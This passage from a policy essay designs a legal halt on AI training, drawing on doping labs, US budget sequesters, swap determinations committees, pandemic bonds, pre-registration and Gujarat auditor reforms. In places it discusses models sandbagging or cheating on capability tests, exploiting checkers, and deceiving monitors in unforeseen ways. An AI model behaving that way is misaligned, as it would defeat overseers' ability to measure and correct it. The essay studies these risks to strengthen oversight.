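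Foreign experts were working at the laboratory for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, so false reports alone would not have been enough to hide doping. By McLaren's account, staff passed bottles at night through a hole in the wall to an adjoining room. Security agents had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps, and staff replaced the urine with clean samples that the athletes had provided months before. The code numbers did not keep the samples anonymous, because athletes photographed their forms and sent them to officials. Some bottles later showed scratches inside the caps, and some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce.

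The Russian government denied running a state doping programme and blamed Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's director, who had become the main witness. In 2018 CAS overturned the sanctions on 28 Russian athletes because there was too little evidence against them individually. That ruling did not clear the laboratory, and physical evidence such as the scratches supports the account that samples were swapped. WADA had kept the Moscow laboratory accredited until November 2015.

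Under the new standard, WADA forbids laboratories from being run by, connected with or subject to a sports organisation, a ministry of sport or any government body responsible for sporting performance. Each laboratory must control its own budget, equipment and staffing. WADA also sends laboratories double-blind samples, which AIMS describes as indistinguishable from routine ones. These are a good check on competence and on dishonesty that affects every sample, but they would be much less useful against a scheme like Moscow's, in which officials already knew which code numbers to protect.

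### What carries over to AI tests

Accreditation is the easiest part to copy. A government could require testing bodies to prove their competence, control their own budgets and get a second opinion on early findings. But WADA expects each laboratory to analyse at least 3,000 samples a year to stay proficient. An AI testing body might see only a few frontier models a year, so it would need to practise on models with known abilities.

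Splitting a sample is easier with AI in one respect, because an exact copy of a model's weights doesn't decay as a frozen sample can, and a second team can test it years later. But if both teams use the same weak test harness, they will make the same error, just as one laboratory can repeat an error when it tests both bottles of a sample. Blind coding is much harder with AI because there are few frontier models, and a tester may recognise one from its writing.

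Sport's appeals process can also be applied to AI halts, as can its presumption that an accredited tester did the work properly. But appeals can be too slow for AI. Landis's case lasted almost two years, while the leading AI companies release new models every few months. Sport often suspends athletes provisionally while a case continues, and a halt could likewise stay in force during an appeal. Delay would then harm the company, so the appeal body would need a short deadline.

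Sport's rule for revised limits would be a poor model for a halt. If WADA lowers a decision limit, the new limit applies only to samples collected once it takes effect, whereas a higher limit applies as soon as WADA publishes it. This is fair to people facing punishment, but a halt is meant to prevent harm, and the same rule in a halt law would give companies the benefit of every revision.

The biggest difference is that a model may respond to its test by refusing, cheating or sandbagging. Athletes try to beat testing by timing their doses, taking masking drugs or swapping samples, but the urine in a sealed bottle can't adapt to the analysis. A second analysis of untampered urine therefore examines the same substance, whereas a model that recognises the test can sandbag every time.

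The target is also far better defined in sport than in AI testing. Chemists in Cologne and Paris can agree on the structure of clostebol and test for the same molecule. There is still some room for argument, because WADA's *Prohibited List 2025* also covers substances with a similar structure or effect to those it names, and includes a category for non-approved substances. But "able to automate AI research" has no comparable definition, so two careful testers could choose different tasks and both claim to be measuring it.

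Finally, sport can keep its rule about violations strict because the penalties are flexible. After finding a violation, a panel can impose anything from no ban to a ban of several years, depending on fault, so it can consider arguments about good faith and accidents when it sets the penalty. The sample clause has only one immediate consequence, a complete stop to training. The tester and the certifier would therefore hear such arguments, along with claims that the model is harmless, while they were still deciding whether it had scored 60%.

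## Certifying a trigger: budget cuts, credit default swaps and pandemic bonds

Under the sample clause, training may lawfully continue until the certifier signs, even if a tester has reported a score of 61 and the company has accepted it. A measurement is evidence that a condition holds, but the legal consequences follow from a certificate, which is an authorised person's statement that it holds. Similarly, the candidate with the most votes takes office only after an official declares the result. A certificate gives everyone the same answer on the same date, but the person authorised to issue it can also withhold it.

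### Automatic cuts to the US budget

In December 1985 the US Congress tried to force itself to balance the budget. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its three main sponsors, set a maximum deficit for each fiscal year, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the estimated deficit was too far over the maximum, automatic cuts known as a sequester would follow, half from defence and half from other programmes.

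The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the President, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, first estimated the deficit separately. If the deficit was too high, they calculated the cut to each programme and sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, who heads the federal audit office, the GAO. The Comptroller General reviewed their figures and reported to the President, who had to order exactly those cuts. Congress then had a short time to find the savings some other way before the order took effect.

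Keith (2001), in *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*, describes the first attempt. The two offices' deficit estimates differed, so they averaged them and got $220.5 billion. The Comptroller General, Charles Bowsher, broadly accepted this, but GAO's *Budget Reductions for FY 1986* (1986) found that the offices had wrongly left about $6.3 billion of defence money out of the pool open to cuts. President Reagan signed the order on 1 February 1986.

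That year's deficit was so far over the maximum that no reasonable estimate would have prevented the cuts. In a closer year, the choice of forecast could determine whether cuts happened. For 1987, the GAO expected the economy to grow by 2.8%, the CBO by 3.2% and the OMB by 3.7%, according to GAO's *Review of the OMB/CBO Initial Report*. A higher growth forecast raises expected tax revenue and so lowers the estimated deficit.

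### Bowsher v. Synar

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of its signing, and a union of federal employees brought a similar case. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the US Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role under the Act by seven votes to two. Congress could remove the Comptroller General for causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. The majority held that this power made the Comptroller General answerable to Congress, and that the Constitution does not let Congress carry out the laws it passes.

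The Act's defenders replied that the Comptroller General was not carrying out the law in any meaningful sense, because the duties were "essentially ministerial and mechanical". Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, rejected this because the Comptroller General had to exercise judgement about the facts and interpret the Act to determine which calculations it required. In the Court's view, interpreting a statute to apply it is the essence of executive power. Hart had made much the same argument about vehicles in the park, but here it determined who could lawfully perform the duties.

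Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Marshall, agreed with the result for a different reason. He thought the Comptroller General was an agent of Congress who would make policy for the whole nation, which Congress can do only by passing a law.

Justice White, dissenting, accepted that the powers were executive but thought the Act's criteria were precise enough to leave little choice of policy. He therefore thought it made sense to give the calculation to someone independent of the President. He also considered the threat of removal remote, because Congress had never used the power and would need either the President's signature or two-thirds of both houses to use it. Justice Blackmun, also dissenting, would have resolved any conflict by barring Congress from using its old removal power and keeping the budget law.

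White was probably right that the Comptroller General was in little danger of becoming a tool of Congress. But the majority was right that the work required judgment, as the averaging and the $6.3 billion correction show. The lower court had found the Act's standards clear enough to guide an official, so the case depended on who held the discretion rather than how much there was. Drafters of a US halt law would face the same question even if they described the certifier's job as arithmetic.

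### Half a billion dollars under the limit

Congress restored the automatic trigger in the *Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Reaffirmation Act of 1987*. The OMB's Director, whom the President can dismiss at will, now decided whether cuts were necessary, and the CBO only advised. To restrain the Director, Congress required the OMB to explain any significant differences from the CBO's figures. It also tied the final estimate to economic assumptions the administration had already published, and limited how far some spending assumptions could differ from earlier ones. The Comptroller General would check afterwards whether the OMB had followed the rules.

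In the new arrangement's second year, the deficit estimate came close to triggering cuts. The target for fiscal 1989 was $136 billion, and the Act allowed a $10 billion margin of error, so only an estimate above $146 billion would trigger cuts. In March 1988 the Congressional Budget Office (1988) had put the deficit under the President's proposals at $165 billion, against the administration's $130 billion. In August Reagan (1988) reported an estimate of $145.3 billion under existing law. The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Sequester Report, Fiscal Year 1989* (1988) raised this to $145.5 billion in October, $0.5 billion under the limit, and there were no cuts.

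The statutory limits on the OMB's assumptions had changed the estimate by more than that. One added $1.1 billion to projected spending and another removed $0.3 billion. GAO's *Deficit Reductions for Fiscal Year 1989* (1988) concluded that the OMB had substantially followed the procedure, but gave no opinion on the estimate's accuracy. In the week after the final report, Congress passed legislation that the CBO expected to add about $500 million to the deficit, which would have used up the remaining margin. The Act had no procedure for reopening the finding.

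The actual deficit was about $17 billion over the target and about $7 billion over the level that would have triggered cuts. The Director worked for a President who wanted to avoid the cuts, knew exactly where the limit was, and produced an estimate just under it. This doesn't show that the OMB cheated, since $7 billion was less than 1% of federal spending and forecasts are often wrong by more. Nobody could challenge the assumptions in court, because the Act barred judicial review of its "economic data, assumptions, and methodologies". Budget Counsel's annotated text (2017) notes that this clause still names the Comptroller General because Congress forgot to update it.

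Certified cuts often didn't last either. Of the three sequesters under the deficit targets, only the first survived in full. Congress cancelled the second after about two months and cut the third from $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion. In 2000 it avoided a different kind of automatic cut by ordering the OMB director to reset a $10.5 billion balance to zero. The GAO also found that attempts to meet the targets had encouraged accounting devices, such as moving year-end paydays into the next fiscal year.

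### Who decides that a borrower has defaulted

A credit default swap is a contract in which the buyer makes regular payments and the seller pays compensation if a named borrower defaults. The contract lists the credit events that trigger compensation, such as bankruptcy or a missed payment. Many swaps pass through a clearing house, which acts as the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller. If courts in different places disagreed about a default, the clearing house might have to pay on one contract without collecting on the matching one. Writing for the trade association ISDA, O'Malia (2025) argues in *Strengthening DC Governance* that clearing would be impossible without a single decision for the whole market.

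Five regional Determinations Committees make that decision, and their rulings bind the parties to standard contracts. Since April 2026, the voting members in most regions have been eight banks that deal in swaps and three investment firms (Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO), according to City AM's *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026). Two clearing houses take part without a vote.

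The committee needs an 80% supermajority, or nine of its 11 votes, to declare a credit event. The eight banks therefore can't declare one alone, and the three investment firms can block the supermajority if they vote together. If neither side reaches 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers. They must be unanimous to overrule a committee majority of more than 60%, but two of the three are enough if the committee was more evenly split.

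The committee members know the market well because they trade in it, so a bank or fund may vote on whether it must itself pay out. The supermajority requirement and the outside reviewers reduce that risk but do not remove it. Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) describes ISDA's recent consultation on the committees, which dealt with independence and conflicts of interest.

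Greece's debt crisis produced the best-known dispute. In early 2012 Greece offered private investors new bonds with a face value 53.5% lower than their old ones. On 1 March the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa unanimously found that no credit event had occurred, because a restructuring counted only if it bound all holders of the debt and investors could still formally refuse the exchange. Critics asked what use a swap was if it didn't pay after such a large loss. On 9 March Greece used a new law to force the exchange on investors who had refused, and the committee unanimously declared a credit event the same day.

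Both rulings fit the contract's wording, and unanimity makes it less likely that members were just voting for their own financial positions. But the contract's definition of a default no longer matched what buyers thought they were insuring against. A certifier of AI halts could face the same criticism for correctly refusing to certify a halt for a model that scores 58 but that everyone considers dangerous.

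A committee can also leave a question unanswered. Ordinarily, a question lapses unless a voting member agrees by the end of the second business day to take it up. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), a March draft, would make the committees automatically consider valid questions about certain cleared or widely traded borrowers. The committees would also try to publish the main reasons for each decision, but would include dissenting views only if the voting members agreed unanimously.

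A more worrying proposal in the draft would let a committee change some of its own rules for a case already before it, including where it thought this would serve "market efficiency". A change would need a supermajority and usually a week of public comment. Even so, a halt law should not let a certifier change the rules after seeing which company they affect.

Since July 2025 a separate Governance Committee has been responsible for most rule changes, and it is not allowed to take part in decisions on credit events, according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2025). But at least nine of the 11 firms that now vote on credit events also appear on the Governance Committee membership list published by Ashurst, a law firm. After discussing the use of private and confidential material, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) told the Determinations Committees to draft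 a procedure for receiving information to help with their decisions. A certifier of AI halts would need such a procedure from the start, because most evidence about an unreleased model is confidential.

### The slowest condition sets the date

The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in 2017 to raise money quickly for poor countries during an outbreak. Investors received interest, partly paid for by donor governments, and would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these:

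- at least 250 cases in total, and at least 250 deaths in the eligible developing countries
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries

AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling firm, was the calculation agent. It applied the conditions to World Health Organization data and reported whether the outbreak met them. Its findings were final and binding on the World Bank and the investors.

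Some of the details became clear only after Covid-19 had begun to spread. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond?* was corrected and clarified several times in March 2020. One of the changes noted that the World Bank had confirmed 31 December 2019 as the official start of the outbreak. Moving that date by a week would have moved the end of the 12-week wait by a week.

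The wait ended on 23 March. By early April the counts of cases and deaths had far exceeded their limits, according to Artemis, a news site on insurance-linked investments. But on 9 April, with more than 100,000 people dead worldwide, AIR Worldwide reported that growth in the eligible countries was not exponential, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. To assess growth in any week, the firm needed the next week's data, and it then had a few days to report. In mid-April it announced that its next calculation had found that the outbreak met the condition.

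The World Bank allocated $195.84 million, the maximum payout for a coronavirus, to 64 countries on 27 April. The last of the money arrived by the end of September. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* blames the bonds' complex conditions for the late payment and for the failure to pay out for Ebola in 2019, but still defends the format.

One can also argue that the payment was early. When AIR Worldwide certified the conditions, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world total. But that count depended on how many people those countries could test, and the bonds were supposed to deliver money before an outbreak became severe.

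All the conditions had to hold at once, so the last one to be met set the date. The waiting period accounted for about 12 of the 15 weeks between the official start and the certificate. AIR Worldwide could have done little about that, because the drafters had chosen the delay. The World Bank facility also had a cash fund that a steering body could release at its discretion, with transfers within days of approval. That fund paid $61.4 million towards the response to two Ebola outbreaks in 2018 and 2019, while the automatic part paid nothing.

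### How the certifier of an AI halt could fail

A certifier might refuse to act by never opening the file. The law could prevent this by putting the halt into effect if the certifier has neither signed nor published a refusal with reasons within, say, seven days of the tester's report. The parties would then argue about when the report was complete, and a company could delay that date by withholding a log. The deadline should therefore run from delivery of the scores, and missing records should count against whoever was supposed to supply them.

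Extra conditions can delay a halt even if everyone is honest. Suppose a halt needs a score of 60%, confirmation from a second laboratory and a finding by an expert panel, and these take two, five and three weeks. The halt starts after five weeks if all three run at the same time, but after ten if each waits for the one before. Drafters may add conditions to prevent false alarms, but raising the required score would do that without the added delay.

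A government that depends on a company's models might press the certifier for a finding just under the limit, and a government in a dispute with that company might press for one just over it. The certificate should state the measured result, the margin and the best opposing estimate. The OMB similarly had to explain how its estimates differed from the CBO's. That requirement didn't produce a more accurate estimate in 1988, but it gave outsiders figures to compare.

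Lawsuits would probably come mostly from companies. A company under a halt loses money and can show a court that loss, as the union could in 1986 because its members had lost scheduled benefit increases. Someone who fears an untested model would find it much harder to show a US court a concrete injury from a refusal to certify. A certifier might therefore learn that only signing leads to court. A law could let another public body challenge refusals, perhaps before a specialist tribunal.

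Courts could also hear some disputes and leave others to technical reviewers. A judge can decide whether generating data counts as "training", but is poorly placed to choose between two estimates of a model's score. I would not follow the budget law in closing the data to all review, because then nobody could correct a certifier who picks convenient assumptions.

### Whether training continues during an appeal

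Suppose the company appeals as soon as the certifier signs, and the court takes 60 days. At the example's pace of 25 points a month, a model that scored 61 would have solved nearly the whole suite well before the ruling. If the appeal suspended the halt, the company could finish training before the court ruled against it. Keeping the halt in force would prevent that, but a company that won its appeal would still have lost two months.

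The budget law generally kept the cuts in place while their legality or final size was uncertain. In August 1989 the first President Bush issued a provisional order that withheld money from 1 October, and he issued a final order two weeks after that date. In *Bowsher*, the Supreme Court suspended its own judgment for up to 60 days so that Congress could use the Act's fallback procedure and vote on the cuts itself. Congress ratified the 1986 cuts by the end of July. The next year, Keith reports, both houses put off the vote while they rewrote the Act. If a halt's fallback requires a vote, the halt continues only if legislators still want it.

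The better default is to keep an AI halt in force during a court challenge, because the company can save a checkpoint and continue from there if it wins. The court could have 14 days to decide whether the company is likely to succeed and, if so, let limited training resume. The law should also keep the halt in force if the court misses that deadline, because otherwise the company would gain from slowing the case down.

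A company that wins could receive compensation for the lost time. This would be fairer and might weaken opposition to the law, but the money shouldn't come from the certifier's budget. An agency that had to pay for mistaken halts but not for mistaken refusals would have a strong reason to refuse.

### The certificate that ends a halt

The sample clause gives no test for lifting a halt, which leaves the certifier with something close to the discretion of Hart's scorer. Pachocki's common limits would at least come with a test, because developers would specify in advance the "concrete milestone" in monitoring that they must reach before crossing each limit.

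A certifier would need an exact description of that milestone. A new monitor may not work, and one that works on today's models may fail on the next. Suppose the milestone requires a monitor to catch planted cases of a model secretly breaking its instructions. If the monitor catches all of 59 independent cases, the certifier can be about 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of cases like them, because a monitor with a detection rate below 95% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect result:

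0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The certifier could check that result, but someone would still have to judge what counts as "cases like them". A more capable model might deceive its overseers in ways that the people who wrote the planted cases didn't think of. The monitor might also raise so many false alarms that nobody could act on them, so the milestone would need to cap their number too.

In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is safe, and that we are unlikely to find a way soon. If he is right, a certifier will probably have to accept weak evidence or leave the halt in place for a long time. This is partly why Stein-Perlman prefers to limit the computation companies use for capabilities work, or to delay their use of new models. Manheim would begin with a full stop to training until there are agreed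 rules.

Pachocki's series of limits makes the problem smaller, because the certifier would only have to vouch for the monitor up to the next limit. If the first limit were a score of 60, a successful test of the monitor might permit training up to 65, where training would halt again and the monitor would be tested on the stronger model. Someone would still have to choose the size of each step, and capability could jump suddenly within a step.

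If the law required proof of safety that nobody could supply, I expect the legislature would end the halt itself, as Congress did with its budget cuts in December 1987. Drafters who want the certifier to lift the halt should set a milestone that testers can check, and the certifier should attest only that the model and its monitor passed that test. If drafters think no available test is good enough, they should require a new law to end the halt, so that legislators take responsibility for the remaining risk.

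## Pre-registration and separation of duties for testers

Even a certifier who signs on the day the file arrives relies on choices other people made weeks earlier. In the sample run, a tester could honestly have reported 57, 59, 60 or 61. If testers can choose the setup, the exclusions and the number of runs after seeing some of the scores, a threshold of 60% does little to constrain them. Scientists have the same problem, and their main remedy is pre-registration, which means recording the test plan and the decision rule, with a timestamp, before anyone sees a result. Auditors rely more on separation of duties, which for a halt would mean having different parties write, run, score and certify the test.

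*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the researcher's choices. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check, even though most of the other combinations gave different results.

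### A plan for the sample clause

A pre-registered plan for the sample clause might look like this. The figures are invented, and the plan uses the graded decision rule for scores near 60%.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Model | The checkpoint saved on 1 March, identified by the fingerprint of its weights file |
| Suite | Version 3, identified by a fingerprint published on 15 January |
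| Setup | A named version of the harness, its tools and the exact prompts |
| Elicitation budget | 10 million tokens and one attempt per task, after two weeks of tuning on separate practice tasks |
| Number of runs | Three full runs, with the average counting |
| Exclusions | Drop a task only if the test machine fails on it twice |
| Cheating | Close the loophole and rerun the task, at most twice; count a task still in doubt as a success |
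| Decision rule | Training continues at 50 or below and stops at 70 or above |
| Retest rule | Between those scores, training pauses for up to two weeks while the tester runs 400 fresh tasks, once; if doubt remains, the halt continues |
| Procedure for doubt | A named referee who has not seen the scores decides in writing within two days |

The model entry needs more than a product name, because a provider can change a model without renaming it. Vaccaro's template has researchers report the exact version, the full text of every prompt, limits on tokens and retries, and how many prompts they tried beforehand. A researcher who tried 15 prompts may have done nothing wrong, but a certifier would want to know whether the chosen prompt gave the lowest practice score.

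Practice tasks have to be separate from the suite. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, calls tuning on the scored tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for tuning and the rest for the final test. With a suite of 100 tasks, that would leave 20 to 30 for the score. The standard error of a score near 57% is about 10 points with 25 tasks, compared with five with all 100, so it would be better to write extra tasks for practice.

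A plan can also include choices that depend on what happens. Vaccaro accepts staged designs as long as the researcher writes the rule for each stage in advance. A plan for testing a halt might double the token cap if the model hits it on more than ten tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would also have evaluators draft the results report and get it approved before they receive the model. If the draft leaves a blank for the score, everyone has to agree beforehand on what each possible score would mean.

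The best time to register the plan may be before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested this idea with 11 setups on 20 language models, using two tasks with known answers. In one, the models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. In 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries, a setup that produced the false result a dishonest researcher would want did not produce it again on the next model released. In the pre-registered part of the study, six of seven such setups failed on the next model.

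An agency could similarly register a plan in January for every model whose training ends after that date. Nobody could then fit the settings to one model's weaknesses. But this would do little to prevent settings that weaken every model, such as a low token cap. A developer who knew the whole plan could also train its next model to do badly in the test harness it specifies. Parts of the plan, such as the tasks, may therefore have to stay secret until the test is over.

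### How a fingerprint fixes secret tasks

If the tasks are secret, outsiders can't see whether someone swapped a few of them after the first scores came in. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, solves this. It is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, so two different files will practically never share one by chance. A sound function also makes it infeasible to recover the file from its fingerprint or to construct two files with the same fingerprint.

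Before the test, the suite's maintainers put the tasks, the answer keys and the automatic checkers into one file. They compute the file's fingerprint and send only the fingerprint to an independent registry, which publishes it with the date. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the tasks. After the test, an inspector receives the file the tester used and computes its fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints match, the tester used the file that existed on the published date, because changing even one answer key would change the fingerprint.

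Publishing a separate fingerprint for each task also helps. In an appeal about task 37, the maintainers could then reveal that task and prove it was the original while keeping the other 99 secret. Before computing the fingerprints, they should add a long random string to each task. Otherwise, anyone with a supposedly leaked task could compute its fingerprint and confirm that it was real.

The registry should accept only one fingerprint per test. Otherwise, a dishonest maintainer could write ten versions of the suite, register all ten fingerprints and later reveal whichever version gave the convenient score. The registry must also be independent. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a plan that was locked before data collection in git, a system that records every change to a set of files. The paper argues that any tampering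 would be visible in the history. That is true if somebody else has an earlier copy, but the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history and choose the dates.

Fingerprints also have technical limits. In 2017, researchers constructed two different files with the same fingerprint under an older function, SHA-1, so a law should let the agency replace a function that has become unsafe. A fingerprint of the model's weights is useful only if the tester can examine the file. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the tester can't tell which file the servers are using. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody changed the tasks, but not that the tasks were good or had stayed secret.

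### What pre-registration did in other fields

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A significant benefit on the main outcome was reported in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials had been registered in advance, which meant naming the main outcome beforehand, while none of the earlier ones had.

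Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some measure of heart health other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick the main outcome afterwards, almost half of them might have claimed a success. This is the best reason to think that registration caused some of the drop. Tougher comparisons don't explain the drop, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But the evidence comes from comparing two periods, not from an experiment, and other things changed around 2000. For instance, fewer effective new heart drugs may have been available to test.

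*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The comparison wasn't an experiment, because researchers chose which format to use, and those who chose registered reports may have been testing less likely ideas.

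Ordinary pre-registration, in which researchers file a plan that no journal reviews first, has a weaker record. In a comparison of 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered, the pre-registered studies had no lower share of positive results, although they typically had larger samples. The contrast suggests that much of the benefit of registered reports may come from the early review and the promise to publish. A halt law should therefore require someone to approve the test plan in advance and require the tester to publish the result, whatever it is.

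Someone also has to compare the final report with the plan. When researchers checked published psychology studies against the original questionnaires, they found that about 40% of the studies didn't report all the experimental conditions and about 70% left out some outcome measures. Readers of those papers had no way to notice these omissions. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones.

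Most of this research is about the risk that scientists want a positive result, whereas a company facing a halt wants a negative one. If pre-registration works as well in that direction, testers should find more models over the threshold. No comparable evidence exists yet for AI halts, so the case for pre-registration here rests on the assumption, which seems reasonable, that choosing among results afterwards is equally easy in either direction.

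AI testers have started to adopt pre-registration, mostly through guidance. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a step-by-step protocol in which evaluators register their plan before running anything and justify any later departure from it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the people who built a test registered its design first. That would expose a maintainer who saw how current models scored and then chose tasks to suit. But standards are still new. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST was still collecting comments on a draft, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

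### Dividing the work

A plan limits what testers can choose, but somebody still has to carry it out honestly. Under the sample clause there are five jobs to divide:

| Job | Possible holder | Jobs the holder must not also have |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks and the plan | Standards agency | Certifying, appeals |
| Running the test | Assigned laboratory | Scoring, certifying, appeals |
| Scoring the answers | Separate panel | Running, certifying, appeals |
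| Certifying the result | Certifier | All the others |
| Hearing appeals | Tribunal | All the others |

The developer should hold none of these jobs. It would still have to hand over the weights and a version of the model that doesn't refuse tasks, and it could comment on the plan in writing.

Different people should run and score the test because the tester has usually spent weeks on the setup and has a stake in its success. The tester also knows the running total. Suppose a model has 59 clear successes and one doubtful case, in which it may have exploited the checker. A scorer who knows the total knows that this decision determines whether the score reaches 60. If a panel instead receives the answers one at a time, in random order and mixed with answers from other models, nobody on it can tell which decision matters.

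A certifier who wrote the test plan would be tempted to defend it when a company found a fault, and one who heard appeals would be reviewing their own decision. Writing the plan and running the tests are the safest jobs to combine, because people who wrote a task are good at noticing when the software has broken it. A formal division of duties can easily fail, as in the credit default swap market, where most of the firms that vote on defaults also sit on the committee that writes the rules.

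Some current proposals would involve developers in writing the tests. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews each provision of OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a US federal framework, under which the government's testing centre would develop its methods together with the companies it measures. Khan accepts that the government lacks the necessary access, methods and staff, but argues that it could acquire all three itself, so joint development is a design choice for closing that gap quickly. For a halt, I would let developers explain their models to the test writers, but keep developers away from the tasks and the decision rule.

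### Who chooses and pays the tester

The best evidence on testers' incentives comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, much less than a proper audit cost, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

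Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
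- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

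Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported their readings truthfully.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not from finding more honest auditors. Because plants were randomly assigned to the old or new rules, this is much stronger evidence than the comparisons of trials and papers. But the four changes were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they support one another. For example, spot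 checks alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The reform also didn't make plants more likely to submit an audit, and roughly 30% in each group did not submit one.

AI developers who choose their own outside testers are in much the same position as the plants under the old rules. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) used the term "evaluator shopping" for the risk that companies will seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund, making them certify their independence and imposing a waiting period before they could take certain jobs. These proposals are close to the Gujarat reforms and,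 notably, come from an AI developer. But the framework's basic requirement is only that each developer engage a qualified evaluator, to which agencies "could" add random assignment.

Gujarat's numbers would not transfer directly. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked on hundreds of plants, so a plant had little idea which auditor it would get. With five developers and perhaps three qualified laboratories, a company could make a good guess and cultivate all three. Checking 20% of tests would also be too little. If there were five tests in a year, the chance that none of them got a check would be

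0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

With so few tests, it makes sense to check all of them.

Paying for accuracy is also harder. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and treat their own reading as the standard, but a second AI laboratory's result can't be treated that way. If the two laboratories were paid for agreeing, both would have a reason to choose the most predictable setup, which may also be a weak one. A flat fee seems safer, with future assignments depending on the quality of past work.

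### A second team that repeats the test blind

The closest equivalent of Gujarat's spot checks would be to have a second team test the same checkpoint with the same suite and plan. The second team should belong to a different organisation, whereas the B sample in sport normally stays in the laboratory that tested the A sample. Neither team should know the other's result until both have sent the fingerprints of their logs to the registry, so that neither can quietly drop an awkward run.

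The plan must specify what happens if the scores differ, because letting the company choose the lower one would bring back the advantage of repeated testing. Some difference is normal. In the earlier example of a model with mixed results on 34 tasks, one run on a fixed suite has an error of about 2.9 points. If each team averages three runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

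2.9 × √(2 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.4

so chance alone will keep it within about five points 95% of the time. The two averages can then be averaged again. A wider gap probably means that the teams did something differently, and the referee should find out what before anyone certifies a score.

An exact repeat catches mistakes and dishonesty, but not a weak harness that both teams share. The second team could spend another week trying to build a stronger setup on the practice tasks, then freeze it and run the suite again. If this produced a much higher valid score, that score should count, provided the plan allowed for it from the start.

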